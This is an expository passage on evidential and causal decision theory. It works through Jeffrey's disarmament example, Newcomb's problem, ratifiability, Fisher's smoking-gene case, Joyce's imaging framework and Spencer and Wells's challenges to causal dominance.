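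If the premise is a claim about evidence, it requires *probabilistic independence*. P(S|A) must equal P(S) for every act and state, so learning what the nation had done would not change the agent's credence in war. A claim about influence instead requires *causal independence*, which means that no act influences which state obtains. *Decision Theory* states the causal version using conditionals. The agent's credence that S would obtain if the agent performed A must equal the agent's credence in S. This test is a little weaker than requiring that acts have no influence at all. Someone who thinks that weapons prevent some wars and cause an equal number of others can pass it, even though the nation's choice might decide whether war comes.

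In Jeffrey's original example, the deterrence advocate rejects the premise on both readings, believing that disarming would help to cause war and is therefore evidence of it. Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by expected utility computed with conditional credences, therefore recommends arming. So does causal decision theory, which ranks acts by the outcomes they can be expected to bring about. Separating the two theories requires a different story, in which an act is evidence for a state but does not influence it.

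### A rival that has already decided

In an invented example, not Jeffrey's own, the rival's leaders have already decided in secret whether to go to war, and nothing the nation does will change their minds. They will still match the nation's weapons, so the four utilities stay the same. But the same political climate affects both countries, and the government cannot observe it directly. A climate that would lead the nation to disarm has probably also led the rival to choose war, and one that would lead the nation to arm has probably led the rival to choose peace. The agent's credence in war is therefore again 0.8 given that the nation disarms and 0.1 given that it arms.

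Jeffrey's formula uses only the utilities and these conditional credences, so it still gives −10 for arming and −30 for disarming. A causal theorist objects that arming would not help keep the peace. If the government thinks it is as likely to arm as to disarm, its unconditional credence in war is again 0.45, and Savage's formula gives −45 for arming and 5 for disarming. Those figures were a mistake in the original story, but the causal theorist accepts them here. Disarming comes out 50 higher than arming whatever the credence in war.

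Causal decision theory can handle both stories with one formula:

EU(A) = P(K₁) × u(A, K₁) + P(K₂) × u(A, K₂) + … + P(Kₙ) × u(A, Kₙ)

Each K is one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. The four columns of the redrawn table can serve as the hypotheses, and the two stories then differ only in the credences the agent gives them:

| | War either way | War only if it disarms | War only if it arms | Peace either way |
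|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons deter | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rival has already decided | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

The first row gives the same −10 and −30 as before, and the second gives −45 and 5. Evidential decision theory gives −10 and −30 in both stories, because it replaces each P(K) with P(K|A).

Suppose a spy has read the rival's orders, which are for either war or peace. In either case, the spy will want the government to disarm, and the government knows this without hearing from the spy. If buying the property might affect the election, Savage's businessman could sensibly ignore this kind of reasoning, but this government's choice cannot change the rival's orders. An evidential theorist can answer that governments in this position do better on average when they arm, and that this one has no reason to expect to be an exception.

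### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers usually discuss this conflict using a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this.

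| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the version in *Decision Theory*, the predictor works from a scan of the agent's brain, the agent is 99 percent confident that the prediction is right, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Jeffrey's formula then gives:

EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

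EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more than taking one in either column, and the agent's choice cannot change a prediction the predictor has already made. If m is the agent's credence that the million is there, causal decision theory assigns an expected value of 1,000,000m to taking one box and 1,000,000m + 1,000 to taking both.

A predictor who is right 50.1 percent of the time is accurate enough for Jeffrey's formula to favor taking one box. Jeffrey points out that the formula favors one box as soon as the credence in the million is more than 0.001 higher supposing you take one box than supposing you take both. The corresponding gap in the disarmament example was 0.5.

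One-boxers point out that they mostly leave with $1,000,000, while two-boxers mostly leave with $1,000. Lewis, who favored taking both boxes, summed up the one-boxers' taunt as "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The usual reply is that the problem rewards irrational people. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells attribute the difference to the rooms in which people choose. One-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains more than $1,000,000, and two-boxers in a room that contains $1,000. In either room, taking both boxes gets more money. The same explanation fits the changed disarmament story, where nations that disarm do badly because they mostly face rivals who have already chosen war.

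This answers the claim that one-boxers choose better, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks a theory of rational choice should be judged by how well its followers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial compromise. An agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem would benefit from becoming the sort of person who takes one box, since the predictor will respond to that disposition. A causal decision theorist can recommend this preparation and still hold that taking both boxes is the rational act once the prediction has been made. In a 2009 survey of over three thousand philosophers, 31.4 percent accepted or leaned toward taking both boxes and 21.3 percent toward taking one.

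Less fanciful cases have the same structure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If they are isolated from each other and know that they think alike, each one's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate too, but does not cause the other to do so.

### Ratifiability

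Jeffrey came to agree that the agent should take both boxes, and looked for a way to get this answer without adding causation to his theory. The philosopher Ellery Eells had a similar aim. On his view, the agent's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, and a reflective agent already knows these beliefs and desires. The choice then adds no evidence about the prediction, so evidential decision theory recommends both boxes. Likewise, a government that could observe its political climate would not need its own decision as a clue to the rival's, and by Jeffrey's formula it should disarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an objection from Lewis and Pollock that some agents lack this self-knowledge, and decision theory should apply to them too.

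In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey proposed that agents should choose a *ratifiable* act, one they would still prefer after supposing that they had finally decided on it. Taking one box is not ratifiable, because agents who suppose that decision become 99 percent confident that the million is there, which makes one box worth 990,000 and both boxes worth 991,000. Taking both boxes is ratifiable, since agents who suppose that decision still prefer both.

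In the changed disarmament story, if the agent supposes they have decided to arm, their credence in war falls to 0.1. Arming is then worth −10 and disarming 40, so arming is not ratifiable. If they suppose they have decided to disarm, their credence in war rises to 0.8. Disarming is then worth −30 and arming −80, so disarming is ratifiable.

In Skyrms's precise version of the test, the agent updates the credences in the states on the supposed choice and then compares the acts by Savage's formula. This version works only if the acts do not influence the states. Applied to the original deterrence story with war and peace as the states, it gives the same numbers as in the changed story and wrongly rules out arming. With the four-state table, arming correctly passes the test. But an agent who has already found states of this kind can simply apply Savage's formula to them, as Skyrms observes,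 so Jeffrey still needs causal judgments.

Some problems have no ratifiable act. Skyrms imagines a mean demon who predicts the agent's choice and penalizes that act, by 50 if it is the first act or 100 if it is the second, but does not penalize the other. The other act then looks better whichever one the agent settles on. Skyrms thinks that an agent who foresees this may as well ignore ratifiability and choose the act with the highest current expected utility.

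A case with exactly one ratifiable act can be worse for the test. Skyrms also devised an example, which Spencer and Wells repeat, with three shells and a reliable predictor:

| | Predicted J | Predicted K | Predicted L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose shell J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Choose shell K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Choose shell L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

An agent who supposes they will choose K prefers L, and one who supposes they will choose L prefers K, so only J is ratifiable. But an agent who is confident of not choosing J expects J to hold nothing and the other two shells to hold at least $9 each. A rule that always puts ratifiable acts first still requires this agent to take J.

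The test also relies on the agent carrying out the decision. If the agent might fail to do so, the act performed may still be evidence about the state, even after the agent has decided. According to Skyrms, Jeffrey's second edition reports such a case from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, about a prisoner whose partner is a clone.

### Jeffrey's final view

Jeffrey later gave up the test, which he said "proved to break down in certain cases", and concluded that Newcomb problems are not decision problems. His last book ends with this claim, which he argues for at more length in *Decision*.

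An agent who faces a real decision expects the probabilities of the acts to change during deliberation, until one of them is close to 1, but the credences in the states conditional on the acts stay fixed. In the original disarmament example, the advocate's credence in war is 0.8 if the nation disarms and 0.1 if it does not, and these numbers do not change as the nation leans toward disarming. If the credence that it will disarm rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the credence in war therefore rises from 0.45 to 0.73.

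Jeffrey thinks that Newcomb problems supply too much information for this to happen. Suppose that 99 percent of people who take both boxes were predicted to do so, that 1 percent of people who take one box were, and that 99 percent of predictions of "both" are correct. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of taking both against taking one are (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 1, so the agent's credence in taking both must be 0.5. If all these figures stay fixed, the agent can never move toward a decision. If they change as the agent deliberates, the agent can't use the 990,000 and 11,000 computed at the start to decide what to do.

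His most realistic example comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in the late 1950s urged scientists to consider whether a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but Jeffrey asks what a smoker who believed Fisher's hypothesis should do. He supposes that 30 percent of smokers have the bad form of the gene:

| | Bad form | Good form |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing to smoke | 0.9 | 0.5 |
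| Probability of cancer | 0.2 | 0.01 |

For a smoker who does not know which form they have, the probability of cancer is about 0.093 given that they continue and 0.025 given that they quit. With Jeffrey's utilities, the expected utility of quitting is 1.8 higher than that of continuing. But if the smoker became certain of which form they had, continuing would have the higher expected utility, by 4.2 with the bad form and 4.96 with the good form. Quitting would not reduce the risk of cancer in either case.

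Jeffrey agrees that this smoker would be foolish to quit for the sake of health, but he denies that the smoker is choosing. In his view, the gene has already fixed the odds of continuing at either nine to one in favor or even, and what feels like deliberation is an attempt to find out which. Quitting may be better news than continuing, but Jeffrey does not consider it the better option, because he does not think the smoker has a choice between the two.

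This is a believable description of a smoker who has repeatedly tried and failed to quit. It is a less believable description of someone standing in front of two boxes, and Jeffrey admits that taking one or both seems plainly within the agent's power. A government that can order its missiles dismantled would also seem to have a choice, even if it knows that governments in similar circumstances usually decide one way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce argued in 2007 that agents who regard themselves as free need not base their beliefs about their own acts on the evidence they had beforehand, because the decision itself gives them new evidence. If he is right, Newcomb problems are real decisions, and defenders of evidential decision theory still need to answer them.

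### Joyce's common framework

In his 1999 book, Joyce treats evidential and causal decision theory as versions of one theory of conditional expected utility, which differ over what it means to suppose that an act is performed. He proved a representation theorem for the general theory, showing that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, they agree with expected utilities computed from some probability and utility functions. The theorem yields evidential or causal decision theory depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the expected utility formula.

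The changed disarmament story shows the difference between the two kinds of supposition. If the government gives equal credence to arming and disarming, its credences in the four combinations are:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Disarm | 0.40 | 0.10 |

To suppose that the nation disarms, an evidential theorist deletes the top row and scales up the bottom one, so the credence in war becomes 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. A causal theorist instead uses *imaging*, which moves the credence in each possibility where the nation arms to the most similar possibility where it disarms. The rival's decision stays the same, so the 0.05 goes to war and the 0.45 goes to peace. The credence in war is then 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, as it was before. In the original deterrence story, imaging would send 0.35 of the 0.45 to war, because disarming would have brought war about, and both methods would give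 0.8.

Joyce's 2000 argument that causal theorists still need Jeffrey's averaging fits this framework. Joyce averages over the more specific possibilities within an outcome using credences that come from imaging on the act, which makes the causal formula partition invariant too.

### Is dominance safe when the states are causally independent?

Under causal decision theory, dominance reasoning seems trustworthy exactly when the agent knows that no act influences the states. If one act is then better in every state, the worse act can't have the higher causal expected utility. This suggests the rule that it is never rational to choose a causally dominated act, which Spencer and Wells call Causal Dominance. They think the rule is false, even though they favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

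Their main counterexample involves a white button and a black button, each connected to a different box. A predictor has put $100 in the box whose button it expected the agent not to press and left the other box empty. The agent can press either button with either hand, and using the right hand earns an extra $5. But the predictor is 90 percent reliable about people who press with the right hand and only 50 percent reliable about people who press with the left.

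| | $100 in white box | $100 in black box |
|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black, left hand | $0 | $100 |

Pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, wherever the money is. Yet people who use the right hand get $15 on average, and people who use the left get $50. Spencer and Wells hold that the agent must use the left hand.

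A defender of Causal Dominance can object that this argument just repeats the case for one-boxing. Spencer and Wells reply that the right-handers cannot blame their rooms, since every room offers the same prizes. This reply is not decisive, because the button a right-hander is about to press is usually connected to the empty box, and switching hands at the last moment would not move the money.

Their deeper reason is that expected utility can guide agents only if some act has the highest expected utility and would still have it on the supposition that the agent chose it. Taking both boxes meets this condition. None of the acts in the button case does, because settling on either color makes the other look better. They conclude that facts about causal expected utility, including facts about dominance, have no bearing on what this agent should do. But the agent knows, before and after choosing,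 that pressing white with the right hand pays more than pressing white with the left. Whether the example refutes Causal Dominance depends on whether that comparison matters when none of the four acts is stably the best.

In a second counterexample, the agent cannot tell which act dominates which. A firefighter has calculated the value of entering a building by each of three doors but has lost the notes, and remembers only that the middle door scored 9 and that one of the others scored 10 and the other 0. Entering by the middle door is sensible even if the right-hand door in fact dominates it. A causal theorist could accept this and limit the rule to agents who know that the dominance holds, which would leave the buttons example as the serious challenge.

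Spencer and Wells keep a narrower rule, that agents who know their own minds and reason perfectly should choose an act if it causally dominates *every* other act. No act does so in the button case, but taking both boxes does in Newcomb's problem, where the agent knows that taking both has the better actual result without knowing what that result will be. In the disarmament story with a rival that has already decided, there are only two acts, and disarming is better by 50 whatever the rival has chosen. The government would still know this after deciding to disarm, so under the narrower rule it should disarm. The deterrence advocate in Jeffrey's original example has no such knowledge and has to weigh the probabilities.
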